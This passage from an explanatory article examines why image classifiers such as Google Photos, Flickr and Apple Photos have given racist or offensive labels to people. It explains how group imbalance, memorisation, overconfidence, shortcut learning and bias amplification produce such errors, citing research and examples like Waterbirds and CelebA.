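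Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes of such errors without an independent audit. In the 2015 case, an auditor would need at least the number of training photos for each skin tone and the rates at which the app labelled people in each group as animals. The auditor could then add photos of Black people, retrain the classifier and see whether the error went away. Google has published no such figures or experiments, and no engineering report on the failure.

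### Why "gorilla" did more harm than "seal"

Why the classifier made the error is a separate question from why the error hurt so much. The app made many other mistakes that upset nobody. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the app had labelled dogs as horses, clocks as hubcaps, and the reporter's picture of a friend's bloody elbow as "food".

Calling a Black person a gorilla has a long racist history. Kayser-Bril traces it to 18th- and 19th-century scholars, such as Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz, who claimed that non-white people had a separate origin from white people. Racists commonly held that non-white people were closer to animals, and exhibitors displayed them behind fences or beside animals. Alciné told WNYC that the word reminded him of slavery, when traders sold people like cattle. If the app labels a white person a seal, he may be annoyed or amused, but the label does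 not repeat an insult that people have used to justify enslaving his ancestors.

A classifier trained only on labelled pictures has no information about this history. The usual loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "gorilla" or to "concert". Training therefore does not discourage the offensive mistake more than the harmless one. Hodjat made the same point when he said that such systems cannot distinguish mistaking a chimp for a gorilla from mistaking a human for one.

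Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told WNYC that people would have to explain to the machine what was wrong with particular mistakes, and that covering every type of error might take thousands or millions of examples. That may be true of offensive mistakes in general, but a well-known slur is much easier to prevent. Engineers can write a rule that withholds certain words from any photo that might show a person, as Zunger's plan for "words to be careful about" implies. The software can follow this rule without understanding racism, but only for words the engineers think of in advance.

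The harm a label does also depends on how many people use the product. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that Google Photos had 500 million users. If each user stored 1,000 photos and the app put a racist label on one photo in a billion, 500 photos would have such a label. No ordinary test set is large enough to reveal an error that rare. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, told The New York Times that a single mistake can have "massive social ramifications". For that reason she supported Google's decision to remove the label, at least for a while.

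One viral screenshot cannot show that the error was common, or even that the app mislabelled Black people more often than white people. The former employees' statements are better evidence of a higher error rate, as is Zunger's admission that the app needed to recognise dark-skinned faces better. But the harm would have been unequal even if the rates had been the same. A classifier that mistakes a person for an animal tends to pick one that looks somewhat similar, so it may label a pale face a seal and a dark face a gorilla, and the gorilla label is more hurtful.

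### Flickr, Facebook and Apple

Other companies' products have made similar errors, some before Google's did. News reports are a poor guide to how often such errors occur, because offensive labels get far more attention than silly ones.

In May 2015, about a month before Alciné's tweet, the photo site Flickr had to correct tags from its new image-recognition software. The software had tagged a photo of a Black man named William as "ape" and "animal", CNNMoney (2015) reported. It had given the same tags to a white woman wearing face paint, and CNNMoney concluded that the software did not seem to take skin colour into account. Two photos cannot support that conclusion, because the software may have been misled by the woman's face paint and the man's skin tone. Flickr had also tagged pictures of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym", deeply offensive labels that had nothing to do with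 skin colour.

Facebook's case involved a video, uploaded by the Daily Mail in June 2020, of a white man's confrontation with a group of Black men who were celebrating a birthday. More than a year later, Facebook was asking viewers whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates", according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, drew attention to the prompt in September 2021. Facebook apologised the next day, turned off the feature and said it was investigating the cause. A prompt like this could depend on a video's images, its text or what its viewers watch next, so the case is weaker evidence of a faulty image classifier than the Google Photos case.

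Apple's Photos app has made a related mistake. In April 2025, the photographer William Damien wrote in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* that a search for "dog" on his iPhone had returned a portrait of his late grandmother, who was from Ghana. He had edited the black-and-white picture to bring out her dark skin against a white shirt, and he thought this had probably caused the error. The app did not make the same mistake with several other pictures of her in his library, which fits his explanation. The only way he could find to correct the error was to delete the picture.

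AlgorithmWatch tested whether skin tone alone could change a label. In 2021 a Berlin lawyer had told the group that his iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". Its staff altered one of the pictures slightly, and the label disappeared. They then ran cartoon characters through Google Vision, Google's image-labelling service for other businesses. In most cases, darkening a character's skin changed the label from human to animal. Because the rest of the drawing stayed the same, the test is much clearer evidence that skin tone affects labels than any single photo could be. But Kayser-Bril does not report how many drawings the group tried, and software may treat drawings differently from photographs. A white colleague also said that her iPhone had labelled her children "Animal", so the error on iPhones did not affect only people with dark skin.

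The group had used the same method a year earlier on a photo of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. Google's software labelled the object a "gun", but changed the label to "tool" when the testers lightened the hand. Google apologised and began to show the "gun" label only when the software gave it a high confidence score. Google called the 2021 result "unacceptable" and said that several teams were investigating. Apple did not reply to AlgorithmWatch's questions.

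## Why does a model make more errors on people it rarely saw in training?

Training minimises the average error across all the training pictures, so a group that appears in few of them has little influence on the result. The network also has to learn what the group looks like from those few pictures, and a small sample gives a poor estimate. Models make far more errors on some rare groups than on everyone else, but hardly any more on others.

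### A 5% group has 5% of the weight

Sorting the training pictures into two groups, A and B, does not change the average loss, but it shows how much each group counts:

average loss = (share of A) × (loss on A) + (share of B) × (loss on B)

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) expresses a model's error on a whole population as the average of its errors on each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. The training loss is weighted in the same way, by each group's share of the training pictures. Suppose 95% of the pictures show group A and 5% show group B, and a small change to the network would lower the loss on A by 0.01 and raise the loss on B by 0.15. The average loss falls by 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.002, so training makes the change, even though the loss on B rises fifteen times as much as the loss on A falls. Training would avoid the change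 only if that ratio were above 19.

The weights matter most when the groups compete, meaning that what helps one hurts the other. A face detector with a single threshold is a simple case. Suppose half the pictures in each group contain a face, and the detector gives every picture a score. Pictures without a face score around 0 in both groups. Faces score around 2 in group A but only around 1 in group B. All the scores are spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If every error counts equally, the best threshold *t* is the one that minimises

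error rate = ½ × [1 − Φ(t)] + ½ × [0.95 × Φ(t − 2) + 0.05 × Φ(t − 1)]

when A makes up 95% of the data. Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The first bracket is the false alarm rate, and Φ(t − 2) and Φ(t − 1) are the miss rates for A and B. The table gives the best threshold for this mix and for three others.

| Share of B in training | Best threshold | A's faces missed | B's faces missed | False alarms |
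|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 15% | 49% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.79 | 11% | 42% | 21% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 7% | 31% | 31% |

The mix of training data affects the errors. When B makes up 5% of the data, the detector does barely better on B than if B were absent. Raising B's share to half reduces misses in both groups but raises false alarms from 16% to 21%. If 95% of the users belong to A, the overall error rate rises slightly, from 16.7% to 17.1%, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy would keep the detector that misses half of B's faces.

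Even with a 50/50 training mix, the detector misses B's faces almost four times as often as A's, because B's faces get scores closer to those of pictures without a face. A detector tuned only on B still misses 31% of them. Lowering the threshold for B alone until its miss rate matched A's 11% would cause false alarms on 58% of B's pictures without a face. Closing the gap requires a score that separates B's faces from pictures without a face as well as it separates A's.

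The scores in this example are fixed, but a real network learns its scores during training. B's faces might score low because the camera records them poorly, which more training pictures may not fix. They might also score low because the network has learned what a face looks like almost entirely from A's faces.

### Few examples make poor estimates

A network learns some patterns that apply to everyone and others that apply to only one group. Rolf and colleagues describe a simple model that predicts a number from several features. Each feature has the same effect in both groups, but each group has its own constant, which makes one group's results higher by a fixed amount. Every example helps to estimate the shared effects, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its constant. The error from that constant is proportional to 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of examples from group g.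 A group with 20 examples therefore has a hundred times as much of this error as a group with 2,000, however large the whole dataset is.

They generalise this into a scaling law, a formula that predicts a group's loss from the amount of data:

loss on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of examples from the group (n_g) increases, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset (n) grows. The last term, δ, is the loss that remains however much data there is. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training a model many times on different amounts of data.

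One of the tests used small photos of birds, horses, cars and planes. The network had to decide whether the thing in each photo travels by air or by land, and the two groups were animals and vehicles. The fitted law for animals had σ = 1.9, p = 0.47, a negligible second term and δ = 0.001. It predicts an error rate of about 20% with 500 animal photos and 7% with 5,000. Halving the error takes more than four times as many photos. If two groups both followed this law and shared a training set of 10,000 photos, the group with 9,500 would have an error rate of about 5%, and the group with 500 about 20%.

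Results differed for other data. In a collection of skin-lesion photos, pictures of older patients helped the model with younger ones, but according to the fit, pictures of younger patients gave almost no help with older ones. For predicting income from census records, the size of the whole dataset mattered more than either sex's share. Rolf and colleagues also found that extra data can do harm. Leaving out one study's photos, which made up 7,401 of the 16,965 in the lesion collection, improved the model's performance on the rest. They warn against reading too much into the fitted constants, because quite different values can fit the same results.

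The law implies that, if groups differ only in size, even a developer who cares only about average error should give a small group a larger share of the training pictures than its share of the population. The best share is proportional to the population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of users should supply about 12% of the pictures, because the model learns more from the first few thousand pictures of a rare group than from the last few thousand of a common one.

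More data removes only part of the gap between two groups' error rates. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides this gap into bias, variance and noise. Variance is how much the model's answers would change if it were trained on a different sample, and it tends to be higher for a group with few examples. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information in the picture. If noise is higher for one group, equalizing the error rates requires either extra information, such as pictures from a better camera, or deliberately making the model worse for the other group.

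### Why some rare groups hardly suffer

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to refit Rolf and colleagues' law and found the results unstable. They turned to a simpler measure, how much a group's accuracy changes as its share of the training data goes from nothing to everything. The change ranged from none to large. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the final stage of training had included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on photos from one source when that stage excluded that source.

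How differently the network represented the groups internally predicted which groups would benefit from more examples. A group's rarity in the original training data and the model's initial accuracy on it did not reliably predict this. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which its last layer uses to pick a label. If the lists for two groups look alike among pictures with the same correct label, what the last layer learns from one group also works for the other.

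In one test, a network had to classify red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. Removing one colour from the final training stage made little difference, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd. Removing the low digits badly hurt accuracy on them, because learning to classify a 7 as odd does not help much with recognising a 3.

The effect of unbalanced training data on a face detector therefore depends on whether it handles dark and pale faces in the same way or relies on features that differ between them, such as the contrast between the eyes and the surrounding skin. Alloula and colleagues studied two large models for reading chest X-rays and found that balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type of X-ray raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. This is good evidence that a demographic imbalance does not always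 cause an accuracy gap. However, they did not test face detectors, and a chest X-ray contains much less information about skin colour than a photo does.

Rarity matters more consistently when a model has to recognise things by name. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Their accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its training examples. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten percentage points, the next ten points take another 9,000 examples.

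### The majority comes first

Imbalance also affects what a network learns first. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the loss into a majority part and a minority part. They proved that when the minority part is small enough, almost any step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. Training therefore first moves toward what they call a stereotypical predictor, a model that fits the majority and ignores the minority. The minority's loss begins to influence the direction of training only near that point.

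One experiment tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. When one class was cut to 50 pictures, the network's accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs, or passes through the training set. The rare class took almost four times as long to reach 90% accuracy as the training set as a whole. With 4,000 pictures instead of 50, there was no delay. The delay was shorter in larger networks, but the largest one still took about two and a half times as long on the rare class as on the whole set.

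A developer who watches only overall accuracy may stop training too soon. In a two-class experiment where the minority made up about 3% of the pictures, the network reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 epochs but needed 140 to reach 99% on the minority. In the same kind of experiment, the parameters of a stereotypical network differed from those of a good one by only about 0.6%, yet training took 469 epochs to get from the stereotypical network to the good one.

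The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the parameters, affects the delay. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss, so a small group produces small changes. Other optimisers rescale these changes, so a weak signal can have a larger effect. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long training stays in the phase that favours the majority regardless of what the minority is. As the minority shrinks, this time grows much more slowly with rescaling optimisers than with plain gradient descent. In experiments on images, text and tables, two popular rescaling optimisers, AdamW and Muon, did better on minority data than plain gradient descent.

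A better optimiser seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. The theory describes simplified versions of these optimisers, and a network that has left the majority's phase may still not have begun to learn the particular minority someone cares about. Bachoc and colleagues also tried AdamW in preliminary runs, and the minority still lagged by a similar proportion of the training time.

### Perfect on the training pictures, wrong on new ones

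Longer training can raise accuracy on a rare group's training pictures to 100% without helping the network recognise new people from that group, because a large network can memorise the pictures. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, so that no pattern linked the pictures to their labels. The networks still learned to give the assigned label for every training picture. On new pictures they were wrong 90% of the time, the error rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

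When trained on true labels, the same networks did well on new pictures. A network can therefore get a perfect training score whether or not it has learned anything that applies to new pictures. If the training set has thousands of pictures of a group, the easiest way to fit them all is usually to use features the faces share. With only fifty, the network may be able to fit each picture using an incidental detail, such as a hat or a patch of background, that will not appear in the next photo.

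*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines a picture's label as memorised if a model gives that label when the picture is in the training set but would probably not give it if the picture had been left out. The paper argues that memorising is often the best a model can do with rare cases, because there is too little data to find a pattern. A memorised example can still help the model label a new picture that closely resembles it. Preventing memorisation could therefore make the model less accurate on groups that are rare in the training data.

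*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why overfitting hurts rare classes more than common ones. The paper studies linear classifiers, the kind that usually forms the last layer of a deep network. In one simulation, each example had 4,000 features, and 15% of the 10,000 examples belonged to the rare class. With so many features, the classifier could get every training example right by using chance patterns to fit the difficult ones, but those patterns don't help it classify new examples.

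Chance patterns can move only so many examples, and the two classes share this limited budget. Moving the few examples of the rare class uses up little of it, so the boundary ends up too close to where new members of that class fall. In the theory, the error rates on new examples are

rare class: Φ(−s + b)  common class: Φ(−s − b)

where *s* measures how well the classifier has learned the real difference between the classes and *b* is how far the boundary has shifted towards the rare one. If s = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the classifier gets 16% of new rare examples wrong and 2% of new common ones, after making no errors at all in training. As the rare class shrinks towards nothing, its error rate approaches 100%.

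The proof covers rare labels, such as "gorilla" in a set of mostly other animals, rather than rare kinds of people within the label "person". Similar evidence exists for groups within a label, though mostly from datasets where a shortcut works for the majority and fails for the minority. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the high training accuracy on the minority there to a small number of neurons that had little effect on the majority. The networks had stored the minority examples separately and did poorly on new ones.

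In theory, making a network larger does not always reduce its errors on a minority group. In the simplified model of *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a larger network always makes fewer errors on the majority. It makes fewer errors on the minority only if the two groups' labels depend on the features in broadly similar ways, and otherwise it makes more. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) found conditions in which a gap in error between groups remains however many parameters the model has. They also showed that one model trained on both groups can have a wider gap than two separate models would, even when the groups are the same size. Both papers analyse models much simpler than a modern image network, so they show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

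### Why the answer isn't "don't know"

Many classifiers have no way to answer "don't know". A formula called softmax turns the network's scores for the labels into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the labels)

Suppose a photo of a person scores 3 for "seal", 1 for "person" and 0 for "dog". The model converts these scores to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If all three scores were ten points lower, the probabilities would be the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A picture that fits none of the labels well can therefore get the same high probability for "seal" as one that fits that label well. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that ignoring answers below a minimum probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Some systems instead give each label its own yes-or-no score,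 so a photo can be rejected for every label. Google is not known to have said which design its 2015 app used.

A model is overconfident when it is right less often than its probabilities suggest. It can be overconfident about one group even when its probabilities are accurate on average. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 90% for every photo in a large set, where 5% of the photos show group B and the rest show group A. If it is right on 91.6% of the photos of A and 60% of the photos of B, it is right 90% of the time overall, so a check that does not separate the groups would miss its overconfidence about B. Imbalance can also cause overconfidence directly. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations, the probabilities became more inflated as one class became rarer.

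Researchers disagree about what happens to a classifier's confidence as pictures become less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a very common type of network is almost always highly confident about inputs far from anything in its training set. At that distance, the network's scores change at a constant rate as an input moves farther away in a fixed direction, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives the top label a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

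Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on pictures that differed more and more from the training data, including noisy photos and sketches. In most of their experiments, the networks' answers drifted towards the average mix of labels in the training set, which is usually an unconfident answer. The unfamiliar pictures produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on constants that are the same for every picture.

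Both findings can be true, because the proof concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, while pixel values have a fixed range. Neither quite describes a photo of a dark-skinned face in dim light, which is much closer to the training data than a sketch is. Such a photo may still produce strong signals, but for the wrong label. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a confidence threshold would catch many very strange pictures, but it could easily miss this kind of error.

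Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar pictures, but it often depends on the same network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many of these tests check whether the network's features look unusual or its confidence is low, rather than whether the picture is unlike the training data. If the network has never learned to tell a certain kind of face from an animal's, its features for that face will look like those for a familiar animal, and the picture will pass the test.

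Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that, during training, a network learns to weaken features that do not help it choose among its known labels, even though some of them would reveal that a picture shows something new. Their method compares the features before and after this weakening, and it recognised unknown objects much better than earlier methods did. An unfamiliar face is a harder case because the correct label, "person", is already one of the network's known labels.

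## How does a model learn cues that hold for one group and fail for another?

Training rewards any cue that helps to predict the labels, even one that has nothing to do with what the labels mean. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can learn to use the grass, and it may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A cue that predicts the label in the training set but not reliably in use is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. When a model classifies pictures of people, a shortcut causes errors for those whom the cue doesn't fit, and they may belong to a group with plenty of pictures in the training set.

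### Why training favours the easy cue

Suppose a cue gives the right label for 95% of the training pictures. A network that takes the shortcut of using only this cue gets those 95% right and the other 5% wrong. An ordinary test set has the same mix, so the network scores about 95% there too. For linear models, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can reduce the error on new data of the same kind.

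Networks also tend to rely on cues that are easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data with several features, each of which was enough to predict every label. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, and scrambling all the others did not change their answers. Networks can rely on an easy cue even when it is the worse predictor. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found networks that learned from a few coarse patterns in pictures where texture matters most, although the many fine details predicted the labels better.

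*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this preference in terms of data compression. One way to record a training set's labels briefly is to state a rule and then list the exceptions. A shortcut is a short rule with many exceptions, while the real pattern is a long rule with few. For example, the short rule might take 100 bits and fail on 5% of the pictures, while the long rule takes 10,000 bits and fails on 1%. If each exception takes 10 bits to list, the short rule gives the shorter record for up to about 25,000 pictures, and the long rule does for larger sets. On partly artificial data, networks moved from simple to complex features as an ideal compressor would. If this account is right, more data can move a network off a shortcut even when the mix of pictures stays the same, but only if the shortcut has exceptions.

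### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study shortcuts. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that about 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The network had to decide which kind of bird each picture showed. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training pictures in each of the four groups:

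| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

After ordinary training, the network labelled every training picture correctly. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the group it did worst on, called worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0%. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average, so errors on them barely lower it. The size of the gap depends on the training settings, and *ExMap* reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% for the same type of network.

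Some of the errors probably come from having only 56 waterbirds on land to train on, but the background clearly matters too. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the training set, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. These figures are close to the 95% average and 0% worst-group accuracy of a network that used only the background.

A network may recognise the right feature and still give the wrong answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a network had to name the background instead of the bird, so the bird became the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the usual pictures but 93.1% on pictures without the birds. The network had learned to recognise the backgrounds, but a mismatched bird could still change its answer. When the task was to name the bird, the score for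 a whole picture was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird adds 2 points for "waterbird" and a forest behind it subtracts 3, the answer is "landbird".

These networks learned more than the simplest cue, unlike those in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. One likely reason is that they had already learned general features from ImageNet.

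The more reliably a cue predicts the class, the less accurate the model is on the exceptions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* also reports a test with handwritten digits in which each class usually had its own colour. Worst-group accuracy was 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated, 85.1% when they matched 80% of the time, 40.8% at 95%, and zero at 99.5%. Accuracy must have fallen partly because the exceptions became rarer.

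In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a large network tends to learn the solution that requires it to memorise the fewest training examples. In one of their simulations, a shortcut gave the right answer for 2,700 of the 3,000 training examples and the wrong answer for 300. The real feature was noisy, and even the best rule based on it would be expected to get about 480 examples wrong. The network therefore had fewer examples to memorise if it relied on the shortcut.

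Larger models did worse on the exceptions in this simulation, even though training gave each group equal weight. With the shortcut replaced by random noise and the group sizes unchanged, larger models no longer did worse. The larger models had therefore done worse because of the shortcut, not only because the exceptions were few.

### Blond men in CelebA

A shortcut can also harm part of a group that is common in the data. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on it to decide whether a person is blond. *ExMap* gives these numbers of training pictures:

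| | Not blond | Blond |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 |

Women make up 94% of the blond people in the pictures, so the network can use a feminine face as a cue for blond hair. A count of men and women would reveal little of this problem, because men make up 42% of the pictures overall. After ordinary training, the network was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on its worst group, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, large networks made the most errors on blond men.

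The training set has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, yet worst-group accuracy was lower. Collecting more photos of men in the same way would not change the association, because it would add about 48 non-blond men for each blond one.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network's preference for simple patterns can put one group at a disadvantage if that group's pictures are harder to learn, even when the dataset is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

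### A thermometer in a dark-skinned hand

Skin tone could become a shortcut in the same way. For example, skin tones are unevenly paired with buses and couches in COCO, so a network trained on it could use skin tone to help identify those objects.

AlgorithmWatch's 2020 thermometer test of Google's software may have found a shortcut of this kind. The software labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". These were different pictures, so something other than skin tone could explain that result. According to Kayser-Bril, in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the testers then lightened a dark-skinned hand with a salmon-coloured overlay, and the label changed from "gun" to "monocular" (AlgorithmWatch's 2021 article gives the new label as "tool").

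The overlay is better evidence, but the published test used only a handful of images, too few to show how often the service made this error or whether it did so more often with dark-skinned people. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images herself and thought it might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias".

In Google's apology, Tracy Frey, a director at the company, said its investigation found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". The statement, as Kayser-Bril quotes it, includes no figures. Within three days of the test, Google had removed the "gun" label from the picture by changing the confidence scores. Such a change can reduce false alarms for everyone, but it would leave a shortcut in place. If dark skin still raises the score for "gun",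 a dark-skinned hand will still be closer to the threshold than a light-skinned one.

Kayser-Bril suggests that the training data contained very few hand-held thermometers and probably showed dark-skinned people more often in violent scenes. That would explain the result, but he presents no evidence from the training data. Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist at the AI Now Institute, told him that American schools, concert halls and supermarkets use weapon-recognition software, which could easily have the same bias. A false alarm from that software would be much more serious than a wrong label in a photo service.

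### When a model exaggerates its data

A model can also strengthen the associations it learns. Researchers call this bias amplification and measure it by comparing the model's answers with the training labels. A model that copies a biased dataset exactly therefore has no bias amplification, as *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example. Its model was trained on imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but the model labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of the new pictures it labelled "cooking". If those new pictures had the same mix of men and women as the training set, the model must have labelled at least half of the male cooks as women.

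Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the association with the more common sex grew by an average of 5 percentage points, but it grew in only 46% of them. For objects in COCO, the average was 3.6 points, and 66% of the associations grew. Associations that were already strong tended to grow more. The activity model was also weak by current standards and got both the activity and a role in it right only about 24% of the time.

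One reason models amplify bias is that they have to guess when a picture is unclear. Suppose the cook's sex is unclear in half of the cooking pictures. The best guess is "woman", which is right 67% of the time. A model that always makes this guess, and gets the clear pictures right, will label 16.5% of the cooks as men, when 33% are. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that when two classes are hard to tell apart, even the best possible classifier may give almost every example the same label, although that label is only slightly more common in the data.

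In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested when networks exaggerate an association in their training data. They inverted the colours of some pictures, like photographic negatives, and varied how much more common inverted pictures were in one class than in the other. The networks consistently exaggerated the association when it was partial. There was no amplification when inversion was unrelated to the class or, in one of the two datasets, when it matched the class perfectly, since nothing remained to exaggerate.

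Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. It was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to spot inversion but not yet the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two tasks, making the class easier to recognise than the group, the networks at first understated the association. Amplification was also greater in networks with very low or very high capacity than in those with moderate capacity, and smaller with very small or very large training sets than with medium-sized ones.

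These results suggest that the risk is highest when a person's sex or skin tone is obvious but the object or activity is hard to identify. The thermometer case fits this pattern, although the experiments used artificial groups and only two classes at a time.

Later work shows that the direction of prediction also matters. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) tested 13 image-captioning models. All 13 weakened the association between gender and task when it was measured from gender to task, but 8 strengthened it when it was measured from task to gender. According to *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the image generator Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance of occupations by 44% relative to US labour statistics, while Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it. These figures compare the generated pictures with the job market,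 not the training data, so they cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

### Shortcuts in current models

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that classifiers trained only on pictures and labels still often learn shortcuts, attending to the background in Waterbirds and to hair colour in a skewed version of CelebA. Adding language guidance during training reduced this.

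Vision-language models learn from much larger and more varied collections, but they use shortcuts too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) identified 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella that makes a model answer "rainy" when the sun is shining. They tested 15 models on artificial pictures containing these cues. The models answered 23% to 51% of these questions correctly, compared with 64% to 85% of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Random guessing would have scored 41%.

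The researchers chose the cues for their difficulty, so these scores do not measure how common such errors are. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The 124 cues correspond to about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. Clear-cut shortcuts may explain only a small share of a model's mistakes, though the strict selection probably missed many other shortcuts.

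Familiar objects can also mislead these models. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered well-known images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the parts. Average accuracy was 17%, and removing the backgrounds raised it by 21 percentage points. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar failure in GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5 answered 93% of counting questions correctly on original pictures but 15% on edited ones, where 84.5% of its answers matched what a viewer would normally expect to see. However, it did better on edited industrial pictures than on the originals.

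Evidence about people is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) measured how strongly models internally associated pictures with each gender. Changing a single colour, for example to pink, could shift this association about as much as switching from one category of occupation to another. The association came from the part of the model that processes images and was present before the later training that shapes how a model responds to users. However, a shift in the internal association does not always change the model's answer.

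A few examples in the prompt can also change which group a model makes more errors on, without retraining. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six vision-language models by including example pictures and answers in the prompt. When the examples showed only one gender, performance usually fell more for the other. On one task, MiniCPM's error rate was initially 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men.

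## Why are image collections skewed, and do billions of images cure it?

Most image collections contain the pictures that were easiest to gather, such as news photos of famous people or the results of web searches for English words, so they show some countries, homes and faces far more than others. Much larger collections help with things that were rare in smaller ones, but they also include more of the web's insults and stereotypes. In the best-documented comparison, training on more data made two smaller models less likely to label Black men "criminal" but made a larger model far more likely to do so.

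### News photos and search engines

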